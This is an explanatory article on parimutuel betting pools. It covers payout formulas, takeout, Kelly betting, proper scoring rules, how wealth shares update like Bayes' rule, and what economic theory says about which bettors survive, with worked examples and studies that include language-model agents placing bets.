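# Parimutuel betting: how a shared pool moves wealth between competing agents, and what it rewards

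## How a betting pool turns stakes into payouts

In parimutuel betting, or pool betting, all stakes on a question go into one pot, and the people who backed the true outcome share it in proportion to their stakes. Racetracks in New York and Japan run their betting this way. The operator keeps a fee and pays out the rest, but takes no side. The U.S. federal *Interstate Horseracing Act of 1978* defines a system as parimutuel if "the participants are wagering with each other and not against the operator".

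In 1865, Joseph Oller, a Catalan entrepreneur who grew up in Paris, opened a business there selling pool tickets assigned to horses at random. In 1867 he switched to a pool in which bettors picked their own horses (University of Auckland, *Joseph Oller*). The French name, *pari mutuel*, means roughly "wagering among ourselves" (Doran, *The First Automatic Totalisator*).

Economists and computer scientists study pools because the bets produce a forecast. The share of the money on each outcome can serve as a probability. Freeman and Pennock point out in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* that anyone who wants a prediction can therefore get one free by letting other people bet. The prediction's quality depends on how people bet, which depends on how the pool pays.

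### The payout formula

The *pool* is the total staked on one question. The *takeout* is the share of the pool that the operator keeps before paying winners. The *pool price* of an outcome is the fraction of the pool that bettors staked on it.

Suppose bettors have staked 60 on a horse called Comet and 40 on its only rival, Dingo. The pool is 100, and the pool prices are 0.6 and 0.4. If there is no takeout and Comet wins, the 60 winning units share 100, so each unit brings back 1.67, stake included. If Dingo wins, each of the 40 winning units brings back 2.50. In general:

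payout per unit staked on the true outcome = (1 − takeout) ÷ (pool price of that outcome)

The Japan Racing Association deducts 20 per cent from its win pool, so there the numerator is 0.8, as Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, write it. The New York Racing Association keeps 16 per cent of win bets and 24 per cent of harder ones, such as naming the first three horses in order (NYRA's *Wagering Info & FAQ* lists the rates). With the 16 per cent rate, the Comet and Dingo pool pays like this:

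| Winner | Takeout | Payout per unit | Winners' gain | Losers' loss | Operator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 0 | 1.67 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Dingo | 0 | 2.50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Comet | 16% | 1.40 | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| Dingo | 16% | 2.10 | 44 | 60 | 16 |

Without takeout, bettors' gains and losses sum to zero for any set of stakes. If the whole pool is S and the part of it on the outcome that occurs is W, a bettor who staked s in all, with w on that outcome, receives S × w/W and makes a profit of S × w/W − s. Across all bettors, the w's sum to W and the s's sum to S, so the profits sum to S − S = 0. With a takeout rate of t, they sum to −tS, whichever outcome occurs.

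This is the sense in which a pool couples the wealth of the people in it: every unit that one bettor gains is a unit that other bettors have lost. (The formula breaks down if nobody backed the true outcome, since W is then zero, and operators need a separate rule for that. When no ticket names all five winners in NYRA's Pick 5, the money left after takeout carries over to the next racing day.)

Tracks usually display odds, not prices, but a reader can recover the prices by dividing 1 by each payout and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For payouts of 1.40 and 2.10, the inverses are 0.714 and 0.476, which sum to 1.19. Dividing each inverse by that sum gives back the prices of 0.6 and 0.4. In *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, a lecture for economics students in Dublin, Whelan (2026) warns that the prices equal the true probabilities only if the fraction of money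 on each horse matches its chance of winning, and nothing in the payout rule guarantees that match.

### Pool odds and fixed odds

When a bettor accepts a bookmaker's odds, those odds are fixed for that bet. *The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026), another lecture in the same course, uses a tennis match to show how pool odds differ. Bettors have put 800 on Aryna Sabalenka and 200 on Emma Raducanu, and the operator plans to pay out 950 whoever wins. At pool odds, a unit bet on Sabalenka therefore returns 1.1875 if she wins, and a unit bet on Raducanu returns 4.75 if she does. The operator keeps 50 either way, a takeout of 5 per cent.

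If another 200 is bet on Raducanu, the pool has 1,140 to divide among 400 winning units, and the payout on her falls to 2.85 for everyone who has backed her, including those who bet when the board showed 4.75. A bookmaker who had sold all 400 units at a fixed 4.75 would instead owe 1,900 on takings of 1,200 if she won. The bookmaker would bear the cost of the later bets, and the earlier backers would lose nothing.

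Bookmakers risk losing money on the bets they accept. *The Past and Present of Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026) cites a study of illegal New York bookmakers, drawn from prosecutors' documents, in which one large operation won or lost $100,000 a day on $500,000 of daily bets. A pool operator carries no such risk and can accept any amount of money on any outcome. Pennock (2004) set out to keep this advantage in a new kind of market, described in *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*. Pools also give bettors some safety, because the winners' money is already in the pot, whereas early bookmakers sometimes ran off without paying (Whelan, 2026).

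Bettors in a pool give up certainty about their odds, which can change until the last bet is placed. Oller partly addressed this by chalking running totals on a slate so that the public could estimate the returns, and tracks have displayed totals or odds ever since. But these figures are provisional, and much of the money arrives late. In the Japanese races that Hanyu and colleagues studied, covering 2004 to 2023, typically only about a quarter of the money had been bet by 20 minutes before the start, and nearly half came in the last five minutes. A bettor also cannot choose to back a horse only if it pays at least 4, as an investor can set a price limit with a limit order on a stock exchange, so the bet stands whatever the closing odds are.

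A bettor's own stake also changes the payout. If someone sees Dingo at 2.50 and bets 20 on it, the pool rises to 120, with 60 on Dingo, and the payout drops to 2.00 for everyone who backed the horse, including that bettor. This effect is too small to matter for a two-dollar bet, but it does matter for a betting firm. *High-Roller Impact* (2016) models pool betting with both kinds of bettor, treating each ordinary bettor's effect as negligible while each large bettor changes the payoffs of all the others.

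### Profit, growth and information

Ann and Ben are imaginary bettors with 1 unit each to stake. Ann gives an event a probability of 0.8, and Ben gives it 0.4. Ann bets her unit on the event, and Ben bets his against it. The pool is 2 units, the price of each side is 0.5, and without takeout the winner takes both units.

*Expected profit* is the average of the possible profits, weighted by their probabilities. Ann expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 by her own probabilities, and Ben expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 by his. Both expect to gain from a pool that creates no money because they are using different probabilities, and at most one of them can be right. If the event's real chance is 0.7, Ann's expected profit is 0.4 and Ben's is −0.4, which sum to zero. Without some disagreement about the probabilities (or a taste for gambling), neither would have a reason to bet.

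Takeout reduces the profit that Ann and Ben each expect from their disagreement. At New York's 16 per cent, the winner collects 1.68 from the pool of 2. Ann still expects a profit of 0.344, but Ben expects only 0.008. At Japan's 20 per cent, Ben expects to lose 0.04, so he doesn't bet, and Ann has nobody to bet against.

Expected profit is a bad guide for anyone who repeatedly bets all their wealth. Suppose Ann stakes everything each round on an event with a 0.8 chance of happening, at a price of 0.5, in a pool so large that her bet does not move the price. Her expected profit is 60 per cent a round, but her chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

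The *growth rate* accounts for this. It is the expected logarithm of the factor by which a bettor's wealth is multiplied in one round, measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. Betting everything on one outcome risks multiplying wealth by zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the growth rate of Ann's reckless plan is minus infinity.

Suppose she instead spreads her wealth in proportion to her probabilities, 0.8 of it on the event and 0.2 against. This is *proportional betting*, also called Kelly betting. Her wealth is now multiplied by 1.6 if the event occurs and by 0.4 if it does not. If her 0.8 is correct, her growth rate is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.193 nats. That compounds to roughly 21 per cent a round and makes her typically about seven times richer after ten. (A pool whose bettors all stake this way moves wealth between them just as Bayes' rule moves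 belief between hypotheses.)

Information is measured in the same unit. The *information* in a signal is how far it moves a bettor's probabilities, on average over the signals that might arrive. If a signal moves them from q to p, the distance is the sum, over outcomes, of p × ln(p/q). *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) gives a scale from an experiment in which language-model agents in a betting pool bet on a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A perfect reading of the bit carries ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A reading that is wrong 10 per cent of the time carries 0.368 nats, and one that is wrong 25 per cent of the time carries 0.131, less than a fifth of the information in a perfect reading.

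The example of the sensor with 10 per cent errors shows why information and growth rate share a unit. A bettor who relies on the sensor moves from a probability of 0.5 to 0.9, and the information is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368. Proportional betting at a price of 0.5 multiplies that bettor's wealth by 1.8 nine times in ten and by 0.2 otherwise, so the growth rate is the same sum. Kelly (1956) proved more generally in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* that at fair odds (odds that match the starting probabilities), the fastest rate at which a gambler's capital can grow equals the rate at which information arrives.

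The equality holds only if the bettor knows how accurate the sensor is. Someone who trusts a reading at 0.9 when it is right only 75 per cent of the time moves just as far from 0.5 as someone whose sensor really is right 90 per cent of the time, but their wealth grows at 0.038 nats instead of the 0.131 they could get by trusting the reading at 0.75. Qian therefore calls the figure computed from agents' reports "claimed information", which matches the real information only if the agents have updated correctly.

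### Paying for honest reports

An operator who wants forecasts can pay people directly for their probabilities instead of running a betting pool, but some payment formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose Ann believes that one of two outcomes has a probability of 0.8, and the operator pays her an amount equal to the probability she reported for the outcome that occurs. If she reports 0.8, her expected payment is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she reports certainty, it rises to 0.8, so she expects to earn more by exaggerating.

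A *proper scoring rule* removes the temptation because no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse expected score, a distinction that *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) sets out. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. Smaller scores are better, so suppose the operator pays 1 minus the score. Ann's expected payment is then 0.84 if she honestly reports 0.8, 0.83 if she reports 0.9 and 0.80 if she reports 1.

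If someone believes an event has probability q but reports p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². They control only the squared term, which is zero when p = q, so reporting their true belief gives the best expected score. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses this score instead of trading profit because an agent can raise its profit by betting heavily on near-certainties without forecasting any better.

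The equivalent for several people is a *truthful* rule. Freeman and Pennock define a *wagering mechanism* as a rule that takes a probability report and a stake from each person and sets what each will receive under each outcome. It is truthful, or incentive compatible, if an honest report maximises a person's expected payment regardless of what the others report or stake. Paying Ann and Ben separately by the Brier score is truthful, since Ann lowers her expected payment by 0.01 if she believes 0.8 but reports 0.9, whatever Ben does. But the operator has to fund the full payments, which are 0.96 to Ann and 0.64 to Ben if the event occurs.

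A pool without takeout needs no outside money. It is *budget balanced*, which is equivalent to the zero-sum identity. But it doesn't guarantee honesty, in the sense that people bet on the outcome they think is likely. Suppose Ann believes an event has probability 0.8, and its price in a large pool is 0.9. Her expected profit is 0.8/0.9 − 1 ≈ −0.11 per unit bet on the event and 0.2/0.1 − 1 = 1 per unit bet against it. So Ann bets against an event she thinks is very likely, and anyone who inferred her opinion from her ticket would get it backwards. To choose well, she also had to know or guess what everybody else was staking.

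The payout rule alone doesn't determine who gains from whom, and the answer varies between pools. Money may move towards better-informed bettors or merely towards those who bet last. The price may be an average of opinions or it may be skewed, as at racetracks, where unlikely winners tend to cost too much and likely ones too little (the favourite-longshot bias). The rule also leaves open whether honesty, early betting and research are profitable. When someone bets early, the running totals let others copy an informed bet and drive down its return. Research doesn't make the pool any bigger. If Ann and Ben each spend 0.1 to learn the winner and then both back it, the price goes to 1, each gets one unit back, and both are 0.1 poorer than if they had done no research.

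## A pool whose bettors spread all their wealth in proportion to their beliefs

Suppose every bettor in a pool uses proportional betting and stakes all their wealth in every round. The operator takes nothing, and nobody adds or withdraws money between rounds. Real bettors rarely behave like this, but under these assumptions simple algebra shows how wealth moves and what the price becomes.

### One round of betting

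A bettor's *wealth share* is their wealth divided by the wealth of everyone in the pool, so the shares sum to 1. A bettor with share w who gives an outcome probability p stakes w × p on it. The price of the outcome is the sum of these stakes:

pool price = sum over all bettors of (wealth share × probability given to the outcome)

The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth. Each unit staked on the true outcome pays 1 divided by its price, which gives the rule for the next round's shares:

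new wealth share = old wealth share × probability given to the true outcome ÷ pool price of that outcome

Bettors gain if they gave the true outcome a higher probability than the price did, and lose if they gave it a lower one.

Ann and Ben start with 1 unit each. Ann bets 0.8 on the event and 0.2 against it, and Ben bets 0.4 on it and 0.6 against it. Together they bet 1.2 of the 2 units on the event, so its price is 0.6.

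| Result | Payout per unit | Ann receives | Ben receives | Ann's new share | Ben's new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| It does not happen | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Because Ann bets on both sides, part of her bet cancels the rest. She would end up with the same money if she kept half her wealth and bet the other half on the event at a price of 0.6. Ben would get his results by keeping two thirds of his wealth and betting one third against the event. These smaller bets, 0.5 and 0.33, again produce a price of 0.6.

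*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses the smaller bets, in which someone who thinks an event is underpriced stakes a fraction (p − price) ÷ (1 − price) of their wealth on it, where p is the probability they give it. Betting on both sides suits a pool better, because Ann can place her bets without knowing the closing price. With takeout, the two versions are no longer equivalent, since the operator would charge her on both sides. At New York's 16 per cent, bettors who staked everything would together lose 16 per cent of their wealth every round, although each bettor's share of the total wealth would change exactly as it would without takeout.

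### Wealth as a prior

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is its old probability, times the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the observation. Bettors' wealth shares update by the same rule, with a bettor in place of the hypothesis and the bettor's wealth share in place of the hypothesis's probability.

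Ann and Ben can represent the hypotheses that a repeated event happens 80 per cent and 40 per cent of the time, respectively. A statistician who began with equal confidence in the two would give Ann's hypothesis a probability of 2/3 after seeing the event happen once. Their forecast for the next round would be 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.667, which is also the next price in the pool. If the event then fails to happen, Ann's share of the wealth drops from 2/3 to 0.4. Her share would also be 0.4 if the two results had come in the opposite order.

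Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated such a pool with 100 bettors who began with equal wealth and whose beliefs about the event's probability were drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds in which the event occurred 10 times, the richest bettors were those with beliefs near two thirds. The distribution of wealth matched the distribution that Bayes' rule would give someone who initially thought every frequency equally likely. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the observed frequency as wealth moved between bettors whose beliefs stayed fixed.

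Averaging the bettors' beliefs treats them as rival hypotheses, which is a poor way to combine what people know when each knows something different. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and Ann and a third bettor, Cara, each get an independent signal that justifies a probability of 0.8. Together, the signals justify 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The pool price is still 0.8, because an average can't lie outside the range of the beliefs that go into it. Blume and Easley distinguish three ways in which a market might predict well: balancing traders' beliefs against each other, selecting the traders with better beliefs, and letting traders learn from prices what others know. A pool of proportional bettors with fixed beliefs can use only the first two.

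### Growth rates in a shared pool

When outcome x occurs, the logarithm of a bettor's wealth changes by ln(p/P), where p is the probability that the bettor gave to x and P is its price. Let q be the probability that everyone gave x before receiving any signals. Then

ln(p/P) = ln(p/q) − ln(P/q)

Averaged over signals and outcomes, the first term on the right is the information in the bettor's signal, provided that the bettor updated correctly. The second term contains nothing about that bettor and is the same for everyone in the pool. It disappears when one bettor's growth rate is subtracted from another's, which leaves

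Ann's growth rate − Ben's growth rate = Ann's information − Ben's information

If Ann reads a hidden bit perfectly and Ben's reading is wrong 10 per cent of the time, her reading carries 0.693 − 0.368 = 0.325 nats more information than his. Ann's wealth relative to Ben's grows by a typical factor of e^0.325 ≈ 1.38 a round, whoever else is in the pool and whatever they believe. For bettors who update correctly, the expected log growth of relative wealth always equals the difference in information. For less ideal bettors, such as the language-model agents on which Qian tested this identity, departures from it measure how badly their reports are calibrated and how far their bets differ from their reports.

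The difference doesn't say how fast either bettor grows. That depends on the price, as a formula in Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, makes clear. If the true probabilities are known, then with distance measured as in the definition of information,

growth rate = distance of the price from the truth − distance of the bettor's belief from the truth

A proportional bettor's wealth therefore grows only if their belief is closer to the truth than the price is. Bettors with exactly the right probabilities never have a negative growth rate, whatever the others do, because their distance from the truth is zero.

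Suppose the event's real chance is 0.7. Ann's belief of 0.8 is 0.028 nats from the truth and Ben's 0.4 is 0.184 nats away, so Ann's wealth grows faster than Ben's by an average of 0.156 nats a round. The opening price of 0.6 is only 0.022 nats from the truth, closer than either belief, so both growth rates are negative in the first round, about −0.007 for Ann and −0.162 for Ben. Ann's expected profit is 0.083 and Ben's is −0.083, so Ann's wealth is expected to rise even though its logarithm is expected to fall slightly.

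Errors made with great confidence cost bettors far more. Qian calculated what four language models would have earned by betting at fixed odds on their own answers to a seven-way choice. The least accurate model was right 79 per cent of the time. On questions held back for testing, its wealth would have grown by 0.915 nats per question if it had bet in line with its measured reliability, but shrunk by 3.255 nats per question if it had bet with false certainty.

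Both of the first-round growth rates for Ann and Ben were negative, which illustrates a general constraint. Weight each bettor's ln(p/P) by their wealth share and add them up. The logarithm curves downwards, so an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Here the average of p/P is P/P = 1, and its logarithm is zero. So

sum over all bettors of (wealth share × growth rate) ≤ 0

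with equality only when all the bettors agree about every outcome that might occur. In money, the gains and losses still sum to zero. The logarithmic loss comes from the risk that bettors take on by disagreeing, since someone who loses half their wealth must then double what remains to recover.

### Two bettors who both know the answer

This constraint does not apply at fixed odds. Two bettors who always know how a fair coin will land can each double their wealth every round at a bookmaker's fixed odds of 2.00. Each then grows at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, per round. This is the *entropy* of the coin, meaning the average information in learning how it landed. Neither bettor reduces the other's winnings, so their growth rates add up to 1.386 nats. In a pool with no other bettors, neither grows, because they only get their stakes back.

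If a third bettor of equal wealth always splits the stake evenly between heads and tails, the informed pair can win money from that bettor. In the first round, 5/6 of the pool is on the true side, so each informed bettor's wealth grows by 0.182 nats and their share of the pool rises from 1/3 to 0.4. The third bettor's share falls to 0.2, which leaves less to win in the next round. However long they play, neither informed bettor can hold more than half the pool, so their total growth is limited to ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats. That is less than each would make in one round with the bookmaker.

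Qian got this wrong at first. The first four versions of *A Mathematical Theory of Value* claimed that the growth rates of agents betting on the same world could never add up to more than the entropy of that world. An outside reviewer supplied the counterexample of two perfectly informed agents at fixed odds. In the fifth version Qian withdrew the claim and kept a narrower one: if agents merge both their money and their signals, they become in effect a single bettor, whose growth can't exceed the entropy. A limit on the sum of separate growth rates, the corrected text says, requires coupled payouts, as in a parimutuel pool. (The closing discussion of limits still refers to the old sum as a "predicted ceiling".)

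Even in a pool, the growth rates must be weighted by wealth before they are summed. Suppose the two informed bettors have 1 per cent of the wealth each, and the uninformed one has 98 per cent. The true side then costs 0.51, so each informed bettor's wealth grows at 0.673 nats, while the uninformed bettor's shrinks at 0.02. The unweighted sum of the three rates is 1.33 nats, nearly twice the coin's entropy. Small bettors' wealth can grow this fast because their winnings are tiny compared with the wealth they draw on.

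### How far the price can fall behind the best bettor

An operator running a pool for its forecasts will want to know how good the price is compared with the forecasts of the best bettor, whom nobody can identify in advance. Beygelzimer and colleagues answer this with *log loss*, a proper scoring rule that charges a forecaster ln(1/p) when an outcome to which they gave probability p occurs. If L is the total log loss of the price over any number of rounds, and Lᵢ is the total for bettor i, who started with wealth share wᵢ, then

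L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

The proof tracks bettor i's share of the pool, which starts at wᵢ. Each round multiplies that share by p/P, so the final share is wᵢ times the product of these ratios. The product equals e^(L − Lᵢ), because the logarithm of each ratio is the price's loss in that round minus the bettor's. Nobody can own more than the whole pool, so wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ) ≤ 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound.

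The argument doesn't depend on how outcomes arise, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks them to make the price do badly. For Ann and Ben, the price's total loss can never exceed the smaller of their two losses by more than ln 2 = 0.693 nats, however many rounds they bet. Suppose the event happens twice and then fails to happen. The prices of the three outcomes that occurred are 0.6, 0.667 and 0.28, for a total loss of 2.189. Ann's loss is 2.056 and Ben's is 2.343. The price's loss is 0.134 more than Ann's, so her share of the wealth has risen from 0.5 to 0.5 × e^0.134, or about 0.571.

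The bound is weaker for a good forecaster who starts poor. A bettor with a millionth of the wealth could outpredict the price by up to 13.8 nats in total before the price caught up. The bound also compares the price only with the bettors, so if all of them are wrong, the price can stay wrong forever.

### Betting only part of one's wealth

Many gamblers find full Kelly betting too volatile and stake some fixed fraction of the amount it recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a different belief. If the fraction is λ, the bettor behaves exactly like a full bettor who believes

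λ × own probability + (1 − λ) × pool price

So λ measures how much the bettor trusts their own opinion relative to the crowd's. For example, if Ann's opinion rests on 10 observations of a repeated event and she thinks the price reflects 30, she should set λ to 10/40, or a quarter, under a standard model of learning a frequency.

The price becomes an average weighted by wealth times λ, so bettors who bet a smaller fraction of their wealth count for less. If Ann halves her bet while Ben bets in full, the price falls from 0.6 to 0.533. If both halve their bets, the price stays at 0.6 but less money changes hands, so if the event happens, Ann's share of the wealth rises only to 0.583, compared with 0.667 under full betting.

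Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the full Kelly amount. The price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled near the true value of 0.5. It closely matched a running average in which each result lost 4 per cent of its weight every round. That weighting suits an operator whose event changes in frequency over time, but the simulated event's frequency was constant, so the extra movement was noise.

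In a market of fully rational people, the price is at least as informative as any one person's belief, which argues for deferring to the price entirely (λ = 0). But if everybody did so, there would be no bets and no price. Though real crowds are less rational, deferring to them is often wise. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the simple average of the forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of the participants.

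Bettors can also learn λ from experience by treating themselves and the price as two forecasters and shifting weight towards whichever does better. The regret bound then applies to a single bettor's wealth. Someone who starts with half the weight on each will never lose more than half their wealth, because agreeing with the price neither gains nor loses money.

### Who is left in the long run

In the example with a true probability of 0.7, Ann's wealth relative to Ben's grows at 0.156 nats a round. After ten rounds she typically has nearly five times as much as he does, and in the long run she has nearly all the wealth. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) proves the general result for a repeated event with a fixed probability. If all the bettors use full Kelly betting and one of them has the lowest expected log loss, that bettor's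 share of the wealth tends to 1 with certainty, and the price tends to their belief. The proof applies the law of large numbers to the logarithm of the wealth ratio, where the price cancels out.

As Ann's share of the wealth grows, the price rises from 0.6 to 0.8. It passes through the true value of 0.7 when she has three quarters of the wealth, but ends up further from the truth (in nats) than it started. While Ben had money to bet, his error offset Ann's. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the same criticism of the economic theory of market selection, that picking out the most accurate trader destroys the accuracy that comes from opposite biases cancelling. Its remedy is to let some agents lean towards the market consensus.

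Kets and colleagues found that smaller bets can keep bettors with such useful errors in the pool. They simulated two bettors with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 about an event whose true probability was 0.6, running each market for 100,000 rounds and averaging over 1,000 runs. With full Kelly betting, only the bettor at 0.8 survived, and the price went to 0.8. When both staked one hundredth of the full Kelly amount, both survived and the price averaged 0.6. The pattern also held with three bettors, as long as the true probability lay between the lowest and highest beliefs. For two bettors, they conjecture that as the fraction staked approaches zero, wealth settles on average at the split that makes the price correct. With a true probability of 0.7, Ann would hold three quarters of the wealth and Ben one quarter.

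A commenter on *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, an online essay about Bayes' rule and betting, objects that if all bettors stake the same fraction of their wealth, the first price will be right but later ones will be wrong, because the weights change less than they should. This objection assumes that one of the bettors is right. If Ann's 0.8 is the true probability, it is ideal to move all the money to her as quickly as Bayes' rule allows. If the truth lies between her estimate and Ben's, it is better to move the money slowly and never give all of it to either bettor, though the price will then take longer to respond when one of them does know better.

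Economists have found similar results for more general markets. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes their 1992 theorem about traders who follow fixed rules for saving and investing. If one trader's rule has the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually controls all the wealth, and prices become what they would be if nobody else were trading. Betting in proportion to one's beliefs is such a rule if the beliefs are correct and no one else saves a larger fraction of their wealth.

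The condition about saving would also matter in a pool. If Ann spent more than about 14 per cent of her wealth each round while Ben spent nothing, he would end up with everything despite his worse forecasts. The 1992 theorem also requires that somebody follows the growth-maximising rule. Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody does, the most accurate trader need not prosper. An expert who is right nine times in ten but always stakes everything on the likelier side will soon be broke, and a less accurate bettor who spreads the money will collect the expert's wealth. The pool then loses its best source of information, which is why Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that prediction markets should offer Kelly betting as an explicit option.

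Sandroni showed that accurate traders win if everyone chooses how much to save and values the future equally. In these models, attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives. The result requires markets in which people can trade claims on every possible future, and Blume and Easley describe how it can fail without them. Over-optimistic traders may push the price of an asset so high that rational traders prefer to spend now and save less, and eventually disappear. Kets and colleagues say that Sandroni's result doesn't apply to their bettors, who plan one round at a time and consume nothing. In their simulations, survival depended on the size of the bets.

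So far the bettors' beliefs have been fixed. In *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compare two kinds of learner in a market with the same rule for updating wealth. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible models of the world and shifts belief between them. A *no-regret learner* uses an algorithm that makes no assumptions about how outcomes arise. *Regret* is how far the logarithm of the learner's wealth falls short of what the best fixed split would have achieved in hindsight. The algorithm guarantees only that regret per round becomes negligible.

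The gap between two bettors' regrets equals the change in the logarithm of their wealth ratio. A bettor therefore survives only if their total regret stays within a fixed distance of every rival's, which is much harder than making regret per round negligible. If a Bayesian's finite list of models includes the true one, their total expected regret stays below some constant. A good no-regret algorithm's total regret may grow like the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Its regret per round then shrinks to zero, but its wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls roughly as a power of 1/T. The algorithm is driven out even though it learns the truth, because it learns too slowly and never wins back its early losses.

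The advantage passes to the no-regret learner if the true model is missing from the Bayesian's list, because the Bayesian then settles on the nearest wrong model and loses a constant amount every round. In one simulation the true probability was 0.7. The Bayesian chose among 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and the no-regret learner among 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. The Bayesian settled quickly on 0.8, so it held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds. But in the second half of a million-round run, the no-regret learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. Small random mistakes in updating are just as harmful. Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian who slightly over- or underweights each new observation never settles on the truth, even when the truth is on the list and the errors average zero.

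Two Bayesians who both have the true model on their lists will coexist, and their priors determine how they divide the wealth. Suppose they start with equal wealth, but one has three equally likely models and the other has four. A Bayesian bettor acts like a small pool in which its models are the bettors, so each Bayesian's final wealth is proportional to the prior weight it gave the true model. The ratio will be 1/3 to 1/4, or shares of about 57 and 43 per cent. The second Bayesian never recovers the money it lost while ruling out the extra model.

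### Whether it pays to bet this way

The usual reason for a self-interested person to bet in proportion to their beliefs is that they care about the logarithm of their wealth, so that doubling it is always worth the same to them. Someone who wants only the highest expected profit would put everything on whichever outcome looks underpriced. Someone who needs a particular sum might also bet differently. If Ann must have 1.5 units to pay a debt and a large pool prices the event at 0.6, proportional betting returns at most 1.33. She would do better to stake 0.9 on the event, which returns 1.5 if it happens.

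Demski's *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* raises this objection for a coalition whose members share control over a decision. A theorem by Andrew Critch shows that any policy that can't be improved for one member without harming another is equivalent to giving each member a weight and updating the weights by Bayes' rule, as if the members were making Kelly bets with their influence. Demski points out that they would have no selfish reason to make these bets. A small change in influence usually has no effect, but at certain tipping points it changes the whole decision, so selfish members would ignore some bets and fight hard over others. The bets make sense because they benefit the group. Demski doesn't extend this conclusion to betting money, but a pool operator has a related problem, because the operator benefits when the price follows Bayes' rule and the bettors needn't care whether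 it does.

Even with logarithmic utility, proportional betting is the best choice only if the bettor's stake is too small to affect the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume throughout that stakes are this small. According to a passage from the evolutionary finance literature quoted in *Dreamtime Finance*, the Kelly rule generally won't maximise growth over a single period, because the price depends on how wealth is divided and on what the other investors do.

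The best stake for a large bettor is easy to derive. Let the bettor have wealth share w and give an outcome probability p. They stake a fraction b of their wealth on it, while the rivals together stake a fraction m of theirs. The price is P = w × b + (1 − w) × m, and the bettor wants to maximise the expected value of ln(b/P). Moving a little money onto an outcome raises b and also raises P, so the marginal benefit is p × (1/b − w/P), which simplifies to p × (1 − w) × m ÷ (b × P). At the best split this must be equal for all outcomes, or else it would pay to move money from one to another. Since 1 − w is the same for all of them,

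b × P is proportional to p × m

For a bettor with a tiny share of the pool, P is almost equal to m, so b equals p and proportional betting is best. When a bettor owns nearly the whole pool, P is almost equal to b, and the best stake is proportional to the square root of p × m, the geometric mean of the bettor's own belief and the rivals' bets.

Suppose Ann has half the wealth and gives one outcome a probability of 0.8, while her rivals split their money evenly between the two outcomes. The condition becomes a quadratic equation with solution b ≈ 0.72. At that stake, the price is 0.61 and her growth rate, by her own probabilities, is 0.066 nats. If she staked 0.8 instead, the price would be 0.65 and her growth rate 0.054. Moving her bets towards her rivals' therefore raises her growth rate by about a fifth, but anyone who inferred her belief from her stakes would think she was less confident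 than she is.

If Ben, with a belief of 0.4, is her only rival and each chooses the best reply to the other, both shade their bets. Ann stakes about 0.72 of her wealth on the event and Ben about 0.52 of his. The first price is 0.62, close to the 0.6 that honest betting would have produced, but much less wealth moves. If the event happens, Ann's share rises to 0.58, compared with 0.67 under honest betting. Later prices therefore adjust less to each result than they would under Bayes' rule.

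In one related model, being large doesn't protect a bad forecaster in the long run. Leoni's *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* studies a trader big enough to manipulate prices in a market of small traders who are unaware of it. If all of them value the future equally and the small traders' predictions become accurate while the large trader's don't, the large trader's consumption tends to zero, just as it would without market power. The model sets some conditions on the small traders' preferences and assumes that people can trade on every possible future, which a pool allows only for the question being bet on.

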